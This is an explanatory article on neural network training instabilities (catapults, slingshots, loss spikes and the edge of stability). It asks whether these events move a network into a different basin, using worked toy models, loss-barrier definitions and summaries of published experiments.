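# Loss spikes, catapults and slingshots, and whether they move a neural network to a different solution

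## What the instabilities are and how to tell whether a network has moved

Loss spikes, catapults and slingshots are instabilities in neural network training. The error that training is meant to reduce jumps or swings for a while, then usually comes back down as training continues. Researchers disagree about what this does to the network. It may return to roughly where it was, or it may reach a different solution to the same task, with different weights and perhaps different behaviour on inputs not seen in training.

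A neural network computes its output from its input using a large set of adjustable numbers, the weights. The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the outputs are on the training data. Every setting of the weights has a loss, so we can picture the loss as the height of a landscape over the space of possible weights. Gradient descent is the basic method for lowering the loss. Each step computes the gradient, which points in the direction where the loss rises fastest, and subtracts the gradient times a fixed number, the learning rate, from the weights. Most training runs use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small random batch of the data, or Adam, which rescales the step for each weight separately.

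### Why overlong steps make the loss grow

For a single weight x, the loss ½ax² is a parabola with its minimum at zero and curvature a. The gradient at x is ax, so one step with learning rate η (eta) takes x to x − ηax, which multiplies x by 1 − ηa. The distance to the minimum shrinks as long as this factor is between −1 and 1. When a exceeds 2/η, the factor is below −1, and each step jumps over the minimum and lands farther away on the other side.

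Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, illustrate this with a curvature of 20 and two learning rates. At η = 0.09, the limit 2/η is 22.2 and each step multiplies x by −0.8. Starting from x = 1, the next positions are −0.8, 0.64 and −0.51, and after ten steps the loss has fallen from 10 to about 0.12. At η = 0.11, the limit is 18.2 and the factor is −1.2. The positions are then −1.2, 1.44 and −1.73, and after ten steps the loss has risen to about 383. Their example also has a second direction with curvature 1, where the factor at η = 0.11 is 0.89, so the run converges in this flatter direction while it diverges in the steep one.

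Near any given point, a quadratic approximates the loss of a real network. The matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian, describes the curvature in every direction. Its largest eigenvalue, called the sharpness, is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction. The stability threshold is the sharpness above which an optimizer's steps overshoot and grow. For plain gradient descent with learning rate η, the threshold is 2/η. Momentum, which carries a fraction β of the previous step into the next one, raises the threshold to (2 + 2β)/η in its most common form, and Adam's rescaling also changes it.

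An unstable run usually recovers in a neural network, though it never would on a true parabola. Either the curvature around the weights or the length of the steps must therefore change during the instability, and much of the disagreement is about which one changes.

### Four kinds of instability

A catapult happens at the start of training, when the learning rate η is so large that the network's initial sharpness is above the threshold of 2/η. *The large learning rate phase of deep learning* (Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues, 2020) found that the loss then grows exponentially while the sharpness falls, and that once the sharpness drops below 2/η, training converges to a flatter minimum than small learning rates reach. The catapult is typically over within the first hundred steps or so. Above roughly six times the critical learning rate, the loss diverges for good in networks built from the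 common ReLU units.

At the edge of stability, the sharpness climbs during training until it reaches the threshold, then hovers at or just above it. The loss fluctuates from step to step but falls over long stretches. In one run by Cohen and colleagues, the learning rate was 0.01 and the threshold was 200. After the sharpness crossed the threshold, the oscillation grew for about 215 steps before it was large enough to make the loss spike. The loss then resumed its uneven decline.

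The slingshot comes late, often long after the network has fitted its training data perfectly. In *The Slingshot Mechanism*, Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022) describe a cycle under Adam and similar optimizers in which the last layer's weights grow fast, the loss spikes, and the weights level off in size, after which the cycle can repeat. They saw it together with grokking, in which a network begins to generalize long after it has fitted the training data. A small transformer learning division modulo a prime reached high training accuracy around step 300, but its accuracy on held-out problems began to improve only after 100,000 steps.

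Loss spikes in large language models are sudden jumps in the training loss during pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), the technical report on the Ling models, distinguishes narrow spikes, which last a few steps and do little harm, from wide ones, which can push benchmark scores down towards chance. *COPUS* (2026), a paper on choosing batch sizes during training, reports only narrow spikes in its own runs, and the loss recovered from all of them without intervention.

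The four occur in quite different settings. A catapult is a single event under SGD, while the slingshot repeats and needs an adaptive optimizer. Cohen and colleagues established the edge of stability for gradient descent on the full training set, without the noise of small batches. A finding about one of the four may therefore not apply to another.

### Barriers, basins and valleys

One way to tell whether a network has moved is to measure how far its weights have travelled. Thilak and colleagues took a similar approach, comparing checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) with the initial weights. They found that the layers below the last one had turned farther from their starting direction after a slingshot. Most researchers instead look at what lies between two sets of weights, which distance doesn't measure.

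The usual tool is the straight line. Let A and B be two sets of weights, say from before and after a spike. A fraction α of the way from A to B, the weights are (1 − α)A + αB. The excess loss at that point is

L((1 − α)A + αB) − [(1 − α)L(A) + αL(B)],

that is, the loss there minus the value that an even slope between the two end losses would give. The largest excess for α between 0 and 1 is the barrier. If it is close to zero, A and B are linearly connected.

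*BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026) gives the more common definition, which subtracts the plain average of the two end losses. The two versions agree when both ends have the same loss. But if the loss falls evenly from 0.3 at A to 0.1 at B, the averaging version gives a barrier of 0.1 even though the line has no hump. The weights before and after an instability often differ in loss, so subtracting the interpolated value is safer.

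As a working definition, a basin is a region whose low-loss points are linearly connected to one another. A valley is a connected set of low-loss weights that may be curved, so two points in it may not be linearly connected.

Valleys can be very large. In *Using Mode Connectivity for Loss Landscape Analysis*, Gotmare, Keskar and colleagues (2018) trained a reference image classifier and six variants, including one with Adam in place of SGD, one with batches forty times larger, and one from a deliberately poor initialization. They found a path with a single bend from each variant to the reference, and accuracy hardly dropped along it. If nearly all good solutions are connected in this way, "the network stayed in its valley" is a weak claim unless it also specifies how far along the valley the network moved.

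The same paper has a case where the loss rises between two sets of weights that may still share a basin. Gotmare and colleagues trained a classifier with a schedule that lets the learning rate decay almost to zero and then restarts it at a high value. On the straight line between the weights at epoch 70 and at epoch 150, with one restart in between, the training loss rose well above its value at either end. Training without restarts showed no such rise. But when they mapped the loss over a plane through the two points, the points did not appear to lie in different basins, in the looser everyday sense of the word. Earlier work had claimed that such restarts move a network out of one minimum and into another.

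### A network with two weights

The smallest example in which all this can happen is a network with two weights. It multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, and it is trained on one example, with input 1 and target 1. The loss, (w₁w₂ − 1)²/2, is zero wherever w₁w₂ = 1. Those points form a hyperbola with two branches, one where both weights are positive and one where both are negative.

The minima (4, 1/4) and (1, 1) both lie on the positive branch, so a path along that branch connects them at zero loss. The loss rises along the straight line between them because the line cuts across the bend of the valley and climbs its side. At the midpoint, (2.5, 0.625), the product is 1.5625 and the loss is 0.5625²/2, or about 0.16.

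The minima (1, 1) and (−1, −1) lie in separate valleys. The loss at their midpoint, (0, 0), is 0.5, and no detour avoids this barrier, because any path from one branch to the other has to take at least one weight through zero, where the loss is exactly 0.5. The two minima still compute the same function, since multiplying by −1 twice changes nothing. They are 2.8 apart, closer than the two points that share a valley, which are 3.1 apart, so distance alone doesn't show whether two minima share a valley.

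The example can also produce a spike. The curvature across the valley at a minimum is w₁² + w₂², which is about 16 at (4, 1/4) and 2 at (1, 1), so a learning rate can be stable at (1, 1) but far too large at (4, 1/4). Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, ran gradient descent on this loss with η = 0.95, for which the stability threshold is a curvature of 2.11. The run started near (1.6, 0.4), where w₁² + w₂² is about 2.7. The loss rose tenfold within two steps, from 0.064 to 0.66, and the run then settled where the curvature was 2.01.

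From exactly (1.6, 0.4), the first step lands at about (1.74, 0.95). The second lands at (1.16, −0.12), the top of the spike, where one weight has changed sign and the loss is 0.64, higher than the 0.5 needed to cross into the other valley. The third step, to (1.03, 1.13), returns the weights to the side they came from, and they end up near (0.95, 1.05). Very short steps from the same start never produce a spike and would have led to about (1.66, 0.60). The barrier between these two end points is roughly 0.003. So the loss can spike above the height of the ridge between two valleys and still leave the weights in the valley where they would have ended anyway, somewhat farther along it.

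The example has no minima that disagree, because all its solutions compute the same function. Farid's paper has a simpler loss that does, (u² − 1)²/4, with minima at u = 1 and u = −1. If u is the single weight of a network that multiplies its input by u, the two minima give opposite outputs for every input. Both become unstable once the learning rate η passes 1. For learning rates somewhat above 1, the weight still bounces around inside its own well, and it starts to hop between the two wells only near η = 1.6.

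These cases give four possible outcomes of an instability:

| Outcome | Example | Barrier on the straight line | Function afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to the same place | (1, 1) back to (1, 1) | None | The same |
| Drift along a valley | (4, 1/4) to (1, 1) | 0.16, and near zero for short drifts | The same here; in a real network it can change on new inputs |
| Crossing into another basin with the same function | (1, 1) to (−1, −1) | 0.5 | The same |
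| Crossing into another basin with a different function | u = 1 to u = −1 | 0.25 | Different |

A network that drifts far enough along a valley leaves its basin, in the strict sense that a straight line between its old and new positions crosses a loss barrier, but it stays in the same valley. A barrier on that line therefore doesn't show whether the network drifted along the valley or crossed into another one. To tell the two apart, one has to look for a low-loss path around the barrier.

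A barrier also does not show that the function has changed. As with the sign flip, swapping two neurons in a layer of a large network, along with all their connections, changes the weights but not the outputs. Kiss and colleagues recount that networks trained from separate random starts can become linearly connected once the neurons of one are reordered to match the other. This works best for very wide networks. In their own tests with ResNet-20, a small image classifier, the barriers stayed large after reordering at both the standard width and twice that width. Telling a reordering from a change in the function requires comparing predictions, preferably on inputs from outside the training set, where two networks with the same training loss can differ.

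People who suspect that a network has really crossed into a different basin sometimes call this basin-hopping, a term from chemical physics. In *Global Optimization by Basin-Hopping and the Lowest Energy Structures of Lennard-Jones Clusters*, Wales and Doye looked for the lowest-energy arrangement of atoms in clusters of up to 110 atoms. Their method assigns to every arrangement the energy of the local minimum that a downhill search from there reaches, which turns the energy landscape into a series of flat steps. It then displaces all the atoms at random, runs the downhill search again, and accepts or rejects the new minimum by a rule that favours lower energy. Their name for the method stuck, though they note that the procedure is essentially the same as an earlier one by Li and Scheraga.

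In a network, "hopping" would mean that the spike acts as the random displacement and the recovery as the downhill search. But ordinary training has no step that rejects a bad hop, and the displacement in a spike is far from random, since it runs mostly along the steepest directions. Hopping is also hard even for a method designed to do it. For the cluster of 75 atoms, only four runs in a hundred found the best structure, and the rest got stuck in the best arrangement of another family.

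### Early commitment

Late instabilities would matter less if training left the choice of basin open to the end. An older finding suggests that it settles the choice early. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, trained a network for k steps, made two copies, and trained both to the end on the same data in different random orders and with different random alterations of the images. They then measured the error at 30 evenly spaced points on the line between the finished copies. A rise of less than 2 percentage points over the average of the two ends counted as linearly connected. (Error here is the share of images that the network gets wrong, so this is a barrier in error, where the definition above uses loss.)

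With k = 0, error along the line between the two copies rose to the level of random guessing for every network except the smallest, which classifies handwritten digits. Copies of ResNet-20 ended up linearly connected if they were made after 2,000 steps, or 3% of training. For VGG-16, another image classifier, 1.5% was enough. Two larger networks trained on ImageNet, a much bigger collection of photographs, had to be copied later, at 16% and 20% of training. Frankle and colleagues repeated the ResNet-20 and VGG-16 tests with a full-length training run for each copy and got indistinguishable results, so the effect does not seem to be due to later copies having less time to drift apart.

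The evidence is strong for the small networks but slightly weaker for the large ones. Measured on the training images, ResNet-50 became stable later, and Inception-v3 did not become stable within the tested range. All the networks were image classifiers, and the only disturbance was the ordinary randomness of the data. Still, any everyday instabilities in those runs after the copying did not send the two copies into different basins.

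A slingshot at step 100,000, or a wide spike in the middle of pretraining, disturbs the network much more than a change in data order does, and it can happen long after the point at which Frankle and colleagues found the outcome was fixed. If it carries the weights over a ridge in the loss, the network leaves the region it settled into early in training. Farid lists this as an open problem for language models and includes both catapults and escapes from a basin among the candidate explanations.

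There are three views of what such an event does. The first is that it moves the network to a different solution. The *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023) describes optimization that "catapults" to a different region of the loss landscape. The second view is that the swings reduce the sharpness until the steps stop overshooting, so the network stays in its valley and at most moves along it. The third is that a fault in the optimizer causes the spike, either a lagging average of past gradients or a rounding error, and that a corrected optimizer would avoid it.

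## The view that instability carries the network to a new region

On this view, a learning rate that is too large for the curvature around the weights drives them out of their current region. They then settle in a flatter one that small steps from the same start would never have reached. The name "slingshot" suggests the same thing, but the view's best support comes from the catapult effect, because Lewkowycz and colleagues found a network simple enough to work out exactly what happens during a catapult.

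### A network with a solvable catapult

The network has one hidden layer of n linear neurons. Its weights are two vectors, u and v, with n entries each, and its output for an input of 1 is f = u·v/√n. The only training example has input 1 and target 0, so the loss is f²/2. This is the two-weight network from earlier with n neurons instead of one and a target of 0 instead of 1. The entries of u and v start as random draws from a standard normal distribution, so f starts with a magnitude of about 1 for any n.

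One step of gradient descent subtracts (ηf/√n)v from u and (ηf/√n)u from v. To follow the curvature as well as the output, define

λ = (‖u‖² + ‖v‖²)/n.

Multiplying out the new u and v then gives two update equations:

f_new = (1 − ηλ + η²f²/n) f

λ_new = λ + (ηf²/n)(ηλ − 4)

Both are exact. The quantity λ is the largest eigenvalue of the neural tangent kernel. The entries of this matrix measure how much changing the weights to alter the output on one training example also alters the output on another. In this network, λ equals the sharpness wherever the loss is zero and stays close to the sharpness as long as f² is small compared with n.

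The catapult follows from these two lines. In a wide network, f²/n is tiny at the start, so λ barely changes and each step multiplies f by 1 − ηλ₀, where λ₀ is the initial curvature. If η is below 2/λ₀, that factor lies between −1 and 1, and f shrinks to zero in a few steps, before λ changes much. Lewkowycz and colleagues call this the lazy phase.

If η is between 2/λ₀ and 4/λ₀, training is in the catapult phase. The factor is below −1, so f changes sign and grows at every step. Each step also changes λ by (ηf²/n)(ηλ − 4), which is negative because ηλ is less than 4. These reductions are negligible at first, but f grows geometrically, and they become large once f² is comparable to n. They continue until λ is below 2/η, after which f shrinks and the loss converges to zero. The loss can't grow without limit, because that would push λ below zero, which is impossible for a sum of squares.

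Above 4/λ₀ the bracket ηλ − 4 is positive. λ then grows along with f, each makes the other grow faster, and training diverges.

The equations also give the length of the event. The output has to grow from about 1 to about √n, and each step multiplies its size by |1 − ηλ₀|, so this takes roughly ln √n / ln |1 − ηλ₀| steps. With ηλ₀ = 3, the output doubles in size at each step, and the growth takes about 5 steps in a network with a thousand hidden neurons and 10 in one with a million. Just above the critical learning rate, where ηλ₀ = 2 + ε, the growth takes longer, with the number of steps increasing as 1/ε. The standard theory of very wide networks misses the effect because it fixes the number of steps and then lets the width go to infinity, so the output has too few steps to reach √n.

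### One catapult, step by step

Take η = 1, λ₀ = 3 and f²/n = 0.01, which could be a network with a hundred hidden neurons and an initial output of 1. The stability threshold 2/η is then 2, and ηλ₀ = 3 is in the middle of the catapult range. The first step multiplies f by 1 − 3 + 0.01 = −1.99, so the loss rises by a factor of 1.99², or 3.96. It changes λ by 0.01 × (3 − 4) = −0.01. Repeating this gives:

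| Step | f²/n | Loss relative to the start | λ | Factor applied to f in the next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 1 | 3.00 | −1.99 |
| 1 | 0.040 | 4.0 | 2.99 | −1.95 |
| 2 | 0.151 | 15 | 2.95 | −1.80 |
| 3 | 0.488 | 49 | 2.79 | −1.30 |
| 4 | 0.829 | 83 | 2.20 | −0.37 |
| 5 | 0.115 | 12 | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 0.019 | 1.9 | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| 7 | 0.009 | 0.9 | 0.26 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

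For three steps the loss climbs steeply while the curvature hardly changes. Almost all of the fall in curvature then happens in three steps around the loss peak. The loss starts to fall slightly before λ crosses the threshold. At step 4, λ is still 2.20, and 1 − ηλ alone would give a factor of −1.20, but the term η²f²/n is now 0.83 and brings the factor to −0.37. The same large f then reduces λ to 0.71, far below the threshold. The run converges with λ at about 0.18, whereas very small steps from the same start would have converged with λ at about 2.99.

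Lewkowycz and colleagues extend the argument to many training examples with arbitrary targets. The errors grow fastest along the kernel's top eigenvector, a weighted combination of the training examples. That combination soon dominates the loss, and from then on nearly the same two equations describe it.

### Catapults in real networks

These results need not hold for deep networks with nonlinear units, so Lewkowycz and colleagues tested the two predicted boundaries on such networks. One had three hidden layers of 2,048 ReLU units and was trained to recognize handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. Another was a Wide ResNet, a much larger image classifier, trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. The lower boundary matched the predicted value of 2/λ₀. The curvature stayed constant early in training at learning rates below this value and fell to less than 2/η at higher ones. The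 loss rose and fell in fewer than ten steps.

The predicted upper limit on the learning rate, 4/λ₀, was too low by a factor of about three for ReLU networks, which kept training up to about 12/λ₀. A network with tanh units came closer to the prediction. Lewkowycz and colleagues suggest that ReLU units may have some further way of reducing curvature. The prediction is still impressively close, given that it comes from a linear network with one hidden layer.

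In another, more direct test of whether the network moves, they trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer on 512 MNIST digits. At step 10, after the catapult was over, they replaced the network with its linear approximation around its current weights. For learning rates up to about 4/λ₀, this approximation went on to reach the same accuracy as the full network, but one made at step 0 diverges above 2/λ₀. The first ten steps therefore seem to carry the network somewhere new, and the rest of training seems to be ordinary convergence around that point.

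The results for test accuracy are more mixed. On the 512 digits, the best accuracy came at a learning rate close to 12/λ₀. A convolutional network and a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 also did best in the catapult range when every run had the same number of steps. But this comparison favours large learning rates, because a run with a very small learning rate barely moves from its starting point in that many steps. Lewkowycz and colleagues therefore repeated it with the number of steps times the learning rate held fixed, and lowered the learning rate at the end so that all runs finished with the same amount of noise. The Wide ResNet still did best in the catapult range. The convolutional network's accuracy stayed level up to the maximum learning rate and was unrelated to the curvature. Flatter minima therefore don't reliably generalize better, even in the paper that argued for them.

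All of these experiments used squared loss, whereas most classifiers train on cross-entropy. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2020) studied the logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes, and the related exponential loss in *Implicit bias of deep linear networks in the large learning rate phase*. They proved that a linear network with one hidden layer goes through a catapult on a dataset of two examples with the same input and opposite labels. Without the hidden layer, there is no catapult. Above a critical learning rate, the exponential loss explodes and the logistic loss gets stuck oscillating. In simulations, Huang and colleagues also found a catapult on four examples whose two classes no straight line through the origin can separate.

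When such a line can separate the data, the three phases no longer apply, because the loss has no minimum at finite weights and keeps falling as the weights grow. A deep network that can fit all its training labels is arguably in a similar position, so the extension may cover less of ordinary practice than it seems to.

The benefit for accuracy again depended on the stopping rule. Huang and colleagues trained linear networks to tell cars from dogs in CIFAR-10. Learning rates in the catapult range gave higher accuracy than small ones when every run had the same number of steps, but lower accuracy when steps times learning rate was the same. The catapult range gave higher accuracy again once they added a final stretch at a low learning rate.

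### Escaping a sharp minimum

*Special Properties of Gradient Descent with Large Learning Rates* (Mohtashami, Jaggi and Stich, 2022) proves that for a certain class of loss functions, gradient descent with a large learning rate leaves a sharp minimum that small steps converge to. A catapult from a random start can't show that large steps would carry a network out of a minimum, because the network hasn't reached one.

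The main argument of the proof assumes that, everywhere in some region around a minimum, the component of the gradient pointing away from the minimum is at least μ times the distance d to it. The gradient then has length at least μd, so with a learning rate above 2/μ, each step is longer than 2d. A step that long always ends farther from the minimum than it started, whatever its direction, so the weights keep moving away until they leave the region.

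Outside the region, the loss has to slope towards a second, wider minimum, gently enough that the same learning rate brings the weights closer to it. If the slope towards the wide minimum is at least m times the distance to it, and the gradient changes at a rate of at most L, a learning rate of up to m/L² is small enough. With m = 1 and L = 2, the limit is 0.25. A sharp minimum with μ = 20 is unstable above 0.1, so at any learning rate between 0.1 and 0.25 the weights leave the sharp minimum and converge to the wide one. The theorem also requires the two minima to be far enough apart, and it then holds for almost every starting point. With a small learning rate, weights that start near the sharp minimum stay there.

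A larger learning rate also amplifies the noise from small batches, but this does not always explain why training reaches a better minimum. Mohtashami and colleagues give an example with a single weight in which a large learning rate settles at the better minimum, while a small one never does, however strong the noise.

They also tried to separate the two in practice with a ResNet-18, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10. To get the noise of a learning rate of 0.01 while taking steps at 0.001, they used each batch ten times in a row before drawing the next. Averaged over three runs, this did better than ordinary training at 0.001, even though the ordinary run had ten times the usual number of epochs, but worse than training at 0.01. Noise therefore accounted for part, but not all, of the large learning rate's advantage.

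Their most direct evidence for an escape comes from the same kind of network. They trained it for 20 epochs at the small learning rate to bring it near a minimum that small steps would find. They then continued with gradient descent on the full training set, which removes batch noise, once at a learning rate of 0.001 and once at 0.01. At 0.01 the loss rose sharply and then fell, and the weights moved in a different direction. After 400 steps they lowered the learning rate to 0.001 again, and the weights kept moving in that new direction.

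Mohtashami and colleagues don't claim that neural networks belong to the class of functions in their theorem. They also say they sometimes use "local minima" loosely to mean undesirable minima, and "global minima" to mean desirable ones.

### Repeated catapults and test error

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2023) argue in *Catapults in SGD* that the spikes throughout ordinary SGD training are also catapults. Each small batch has its own kernel and therefore its own critical learning rate. A learning rate that is safe for the whole dataset can be too large for some batches, and the loss spikes when SGD trains on one of them.

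They tested this on a hundred synthetic examples with a batch size of one. They doubled the input and target of one example, which cut its critical learning rate to a quarter, and set the learning rate between that value and the critical rate of the other examples. The loss spiked only on steps that used the altered example. In three networks trained on 128 CIFAR-10 images with batches of 32, the learning rate exceeded the current batch's critical rate on 95% to 97% of the steps on which the training loss rose.

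The spikes also had the other features of a catapult, and the kernel's largest eigenvalue fell at each one. Zhu and colleagues split the training loss into the part along the kernel's top eigenvector and the rest. The spike occurred entirely in the first part, while the rest kept falling almost undisturbed. This held for a Wide ResNet and a small vision transformer as well as for simpler networks, though always with squared loss and mostly on very small training sets.

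Training can also include several catapults in succession. Each catapult lowers the curvature, which raises the critical learning rate, and increasing the learning rate above this new critical value sets off another catapult. Zhu and colleagues used this procedure to train networks at learning rates that made the same networks diverge when used from the start. On most of their tasks, test error fell with each added catapult.

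Zhu and colleagues' explanation is that catapults help a network learn which features of the input matter. They measure this with the average gradient outer product. To compute it, they take the gradient of the output with respect to each training input (not the weights), multiply it by its own transpose to get a matrix, and average these matrices over the training set. The result shows which directions in the input change the output most. They compare it with the same matrix for the true function using cosine similarity, which is 1 for a perfect match.

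In one task, the inputs had 100 coordinates and the target was the product of two of them, plus a little noise. The learning rate was half the critical rate for the full training set, so full-batch training had no catapults, but they became more frequent as the batches got smaller. As the batch size fell from all 2,000 examples to 50, 10 and 5, the test loss fell from 0.74 to 0.71, 0.59 and 0.42, and the similarity rose from 0.81 to 0.84, 0.89 and 0.95. The networks fit the training data about equally well, since every run stopped at the same low training loss, but they behaved quite differently on new inputs.

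When Zhu and colleagues repeated the comparison at a twentieth of that learning rate, which is too low to cause catapults, batch size made little difference. This control is useful, but lowering the learning rate also removes most of the effect of batch noise, so the result could be due to either change. Their full-batch runs with a rising learning rate are better evidence, because they have no batch noise and still improved with more catapults.

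Catapults are not the only way to get this benefit. Networks that started from weights a tenth of the usual size had the best feature match and the lowest test error in the comparison, ahead of those with several catapults. When the target depended equally on all directions of the input, so that there were no special features to find, catapults improved neither measure. For the photographs, where the true function is unknown, Zhu and colleagues used a highly accurate network as a stand-in, so the similarity only measures how closely a network resembles a more accurate one.

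### Movement without a barrier

There is good evidence that catapults end at much lower curvature, that the weights travel far, and that the resulting networks can generalize differently. The solvable network shows that these findings don't imply that the network has crossed a ridge into another basin.

A gradient step multiplies the sum u + v by 1 − ηf/√n and the difference u − v by 1 + ηf/√n. As long as both factors are positive, only the lengths of the sum and the difference can change, not their directions. In the run in the table, |ηf/√n| peaked at about 0.91, so both factors stayed positive. The output is zero exactly when the sum and the difference have equal length. From the same start, small steps and the catapult therefore reach solutions where the sum and the difference keep their original directions and are equal in length, so the two solutions can differ only in overall scale.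 The catapult's solution is the small-step solution with every weight multiplied by about 0.24.

Scaling all the weights of a solution leaves its output at zero, so the loss is zero everywhere on the straight line between the two solutions. With no barrier between them, the solutions lie in a single basin, even though the curvature at one is about 17 times the curvature at the other and the catapult moved the weights by about 76% of their initial length, compared with about 3% for small steps.

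When η is closer to its upper limit of 4/λ₀, ηf/√n can exceed 1. The sum or the difference then reverses direction, and the loss can rise and fall along the straight line between the two solutions. But they are always connected by another path, which shrinks one solution to zero and then grows the other from there, keeping the loss at zero throughout. All the minima therefore form one connected set, and they all compute the same function. Huang and colleagues' two-example case has the same structure, so their proof doesn't show a crossing either.

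Mohtashami and colleagues' theorem does involve a barrier, because it assumes a minimum that is steep in every direction. Minima of large networks are rarely like that. Mohtashami and colleagues note in their review of earlier work that networks with many more weights than they need satisfy this kind of condition in most directions but not all. In the remaining, flatter directions, the weights can leave a sharp spot by sliding along the valley. The new direction that the ResNet-18 took at the higher learning rate is as consistent with a slide around a bend as with a jump over a ridge. A loss peak is also consistent with both, as the two-weight network showed. Telling them apart would require measuring the loss at points between the old and new weights, as others have done after raising the learning rate.

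Timing is also a problem for extending the argument from catapults to later spikes. The original catapult ends long before the choice of basin was settled in Frankle and colleagues' tests. If the catapult does change the basin, it does so at a stage when even changing the order of the data would lead to a different one.

### What the view can still claim

Someone who favours relocation can reply that the loss barrier is the wrong test, because two points may lie in the same valley even though gradient descent cannot get from one to the other. The gradient is zero on the floor of a zero-loss valley, so in the solvable network, gradient descent with small steps stays at a curvature of 2.99 once it arrives there. From the same start, it reaches 0.18 only with an unstable learning rate. If Gotmare and colleagues are right that low-loss paths connect nearly all good solutions, a test that counts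 every connected pair as the same place would also ignore differences that matter in practice, such as the gap between test losses of 0.42 and 0.74.

This reply is somewhat persuasive, and it also fits the ResNet-18 run, where lowering the learning rate did not make the weights retrace their path. But the claim then becomes that the network ends up somewhere small steps would not have taken it. That is well supported for catapults under squared loss, though it can be true even if the network never leaves its valley. Zhu and colleagues' test losses compare whole training runs, some with many spikes and others with none, so they don't show how much any single spike changed the function.

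The reply's stronger point is that the solvable network is a special case. Scaling the weights of a solution keeps the loss at zero only because the target is zero, and all the minima compute the same function because a linear network with a single input can fit a single example in only one way. A deep nonlinear network can have solutions that fit the training data but disagree elsewhere, and the two update equations don't rule out a barrier between them. Mohtashami and colleagues have shown that large steps would get over such a barrier if the minimum behind it were sharp enough on all sides. Whether training ever reaches such a minimum is an empirical question. They suspect that networks escape sharp regions all the time, but they say the smaller rises in loss they saw after the first peak may be oscillation around a fixed centre, which they distinguish from escaping.

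## The view that the network stays in its valley

The second view is that the weights normally oscillate around a centre. An instability corrects itself, because larger swings push the weights harder towards lower curvature. The best evidence comes from the edge of stability, where this correction happens repeatedly in a single run.

### Sharpness that rises to a ceiling

Cohen and colleagues first trained a network with two hidden layers of 200 tanh units to classify 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, using steps small enough to keep training stable throughout. At a learning rate of 2/600, the sharpness dipped briefly and then climbed for the rest of training, without reaching the threshold of 600. They call this climb progressive sharpening. In a VGG network trained with steps so small that they approximate continuous motion, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. The effect is weaker in wide or shallow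 networks and on easy tasks. With cross-entropy loss, the sharpness drops again at the end of training, when the network assigns high probability to its answers.

At larger learning rates, the sharpness climbs in the same way but stops at 2/η. Cohen and colleagues found this in eleven small architectures, each with both squared loss and cross-entropy, and in three standard image classifiers and a transformer trained on text. Avoiding the threshold would make training much slower. The VGG network would need a learning rate below 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps, whereas it finished in 329 steps at a learning rate of 0.16. Full-batch training of such networks is therefore usually unstable.

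Cohen and colleagues also trained a network at a learning rate of 2/200 until it was at the edge of stability, then cut the rate to 2/300 at step 6,000. The sharpness immediately began to rise and stopped only at the new threshold of 300. This counts against the idea that an instability moves the network to a flat region where it then stays. The network had tended to sharpen all along, but the oscillation had prevented it from sharpening further. Cohen and colleagues suggest that training at the edge of stability may amount to an endless series of tiny catapults.

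### How oscillation lowers the sharpness

Cohen and colleagues could not explain why these runs don't diverge. *Self-Stabilization* (Damian, Nichani and Lee, 2022) explains it using the cubic term of the loss, which the usual quadratic approximation leaves out.

Imagine a valley, and let x be the distance of the weights from its floor in the steepest direction. If L is the loss on the floor and S is the sharpness there, the loss at the weights is about

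L + ½Sx².

Across the valley, the slope is Sx, so a gradient step multiplies x by 1 − ηS, as on any parabola. Along the valley, both L and S change from place to place, so the gradient is

∇L + ½x²∇S.

The second term is the cubic one, since a change in curvature is a third derivative. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so whenever the weights are off the valley floor, each step also pushes them towards lower sharpness. This push is proportional to x², so it has the same direction on both sides of the valley and adds up as the weights oscillate, while the sideways steps largely cancel out.

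Damian and colleagues call this self-stabilization. To follow it over time, they track x together with y, the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η. They also define α = −∇L·∇S, which measures how fast ordinary descent raises the sharpness, and β = ‖∇S‖², which measures how strongly the oscillation lowers it. If only one direction is unstable, and α and β stay roughly constant, the two variables follow

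x_new = −(1 + ηy)x

y_new = y + η(α − βx²/2).

The first equation multiplies x by 1 − ηS, where S = 2/η + y. The second gives the change in sharpness when the weights move by −η(∇L + ½x²∇S). The two effects balance when y is zero and the size of x is √(2α/β), which Damian and colleagues call δ.

### One cycle in a toy valley

Li, Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Loss Spike in Training Neural Networks*, give a small loss function with a valley of this kind. With p for the position along the valley, it is

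(50p + 200)x² − p + 5.

As p grows, the floor falls but the sharpness, 100p + 400, rises. Li and colleagues call this a "lower-loss-as-sharper" structure. The two equations above are exact for this function, with α = 100 and β = 10,000. With η = 0.01 the threshold is 200, which the sharpness reaches at p = −2. A run that starts there with x = 0.01 goes as follows:

| Step | Size of x | Sharpness | Loss |
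|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 200 | 7.0 |
| 10 | 0.015 | 210 | 6.9 |
| 20 | 0.059 | 219 | 7.2 |
| 25 | 0.152 | 222 | 9.3 |
| 28 | 0.276 | 220 | 15.2 |
| 32 | 0.464 | 198 | 28.3 |
| 34 | 0.397 | 179 | 21.3 |
| 37 | 0.152 | 166 | 9.2 |
| 41 | 0.030 | 168 | 7.4 |
| 73 | 0.0001 | 200 | 7.0 |

At first the sharpness rises by about 1 per step and the loss falls a little, because the weights are moving down the valley and the oscillation is still tiny. Around step 25 the size of x passes δ, which is 0.14 here, and the sharpness starts to fall. It is still above 200, so the oscillation keeps growing until step 32, when the loss is four times its starting value. The oscillation then shrinks within a few steps. By step 73 the sharpness is back at the threshold, p is back at −2, and the weights are almost exactly where they started.

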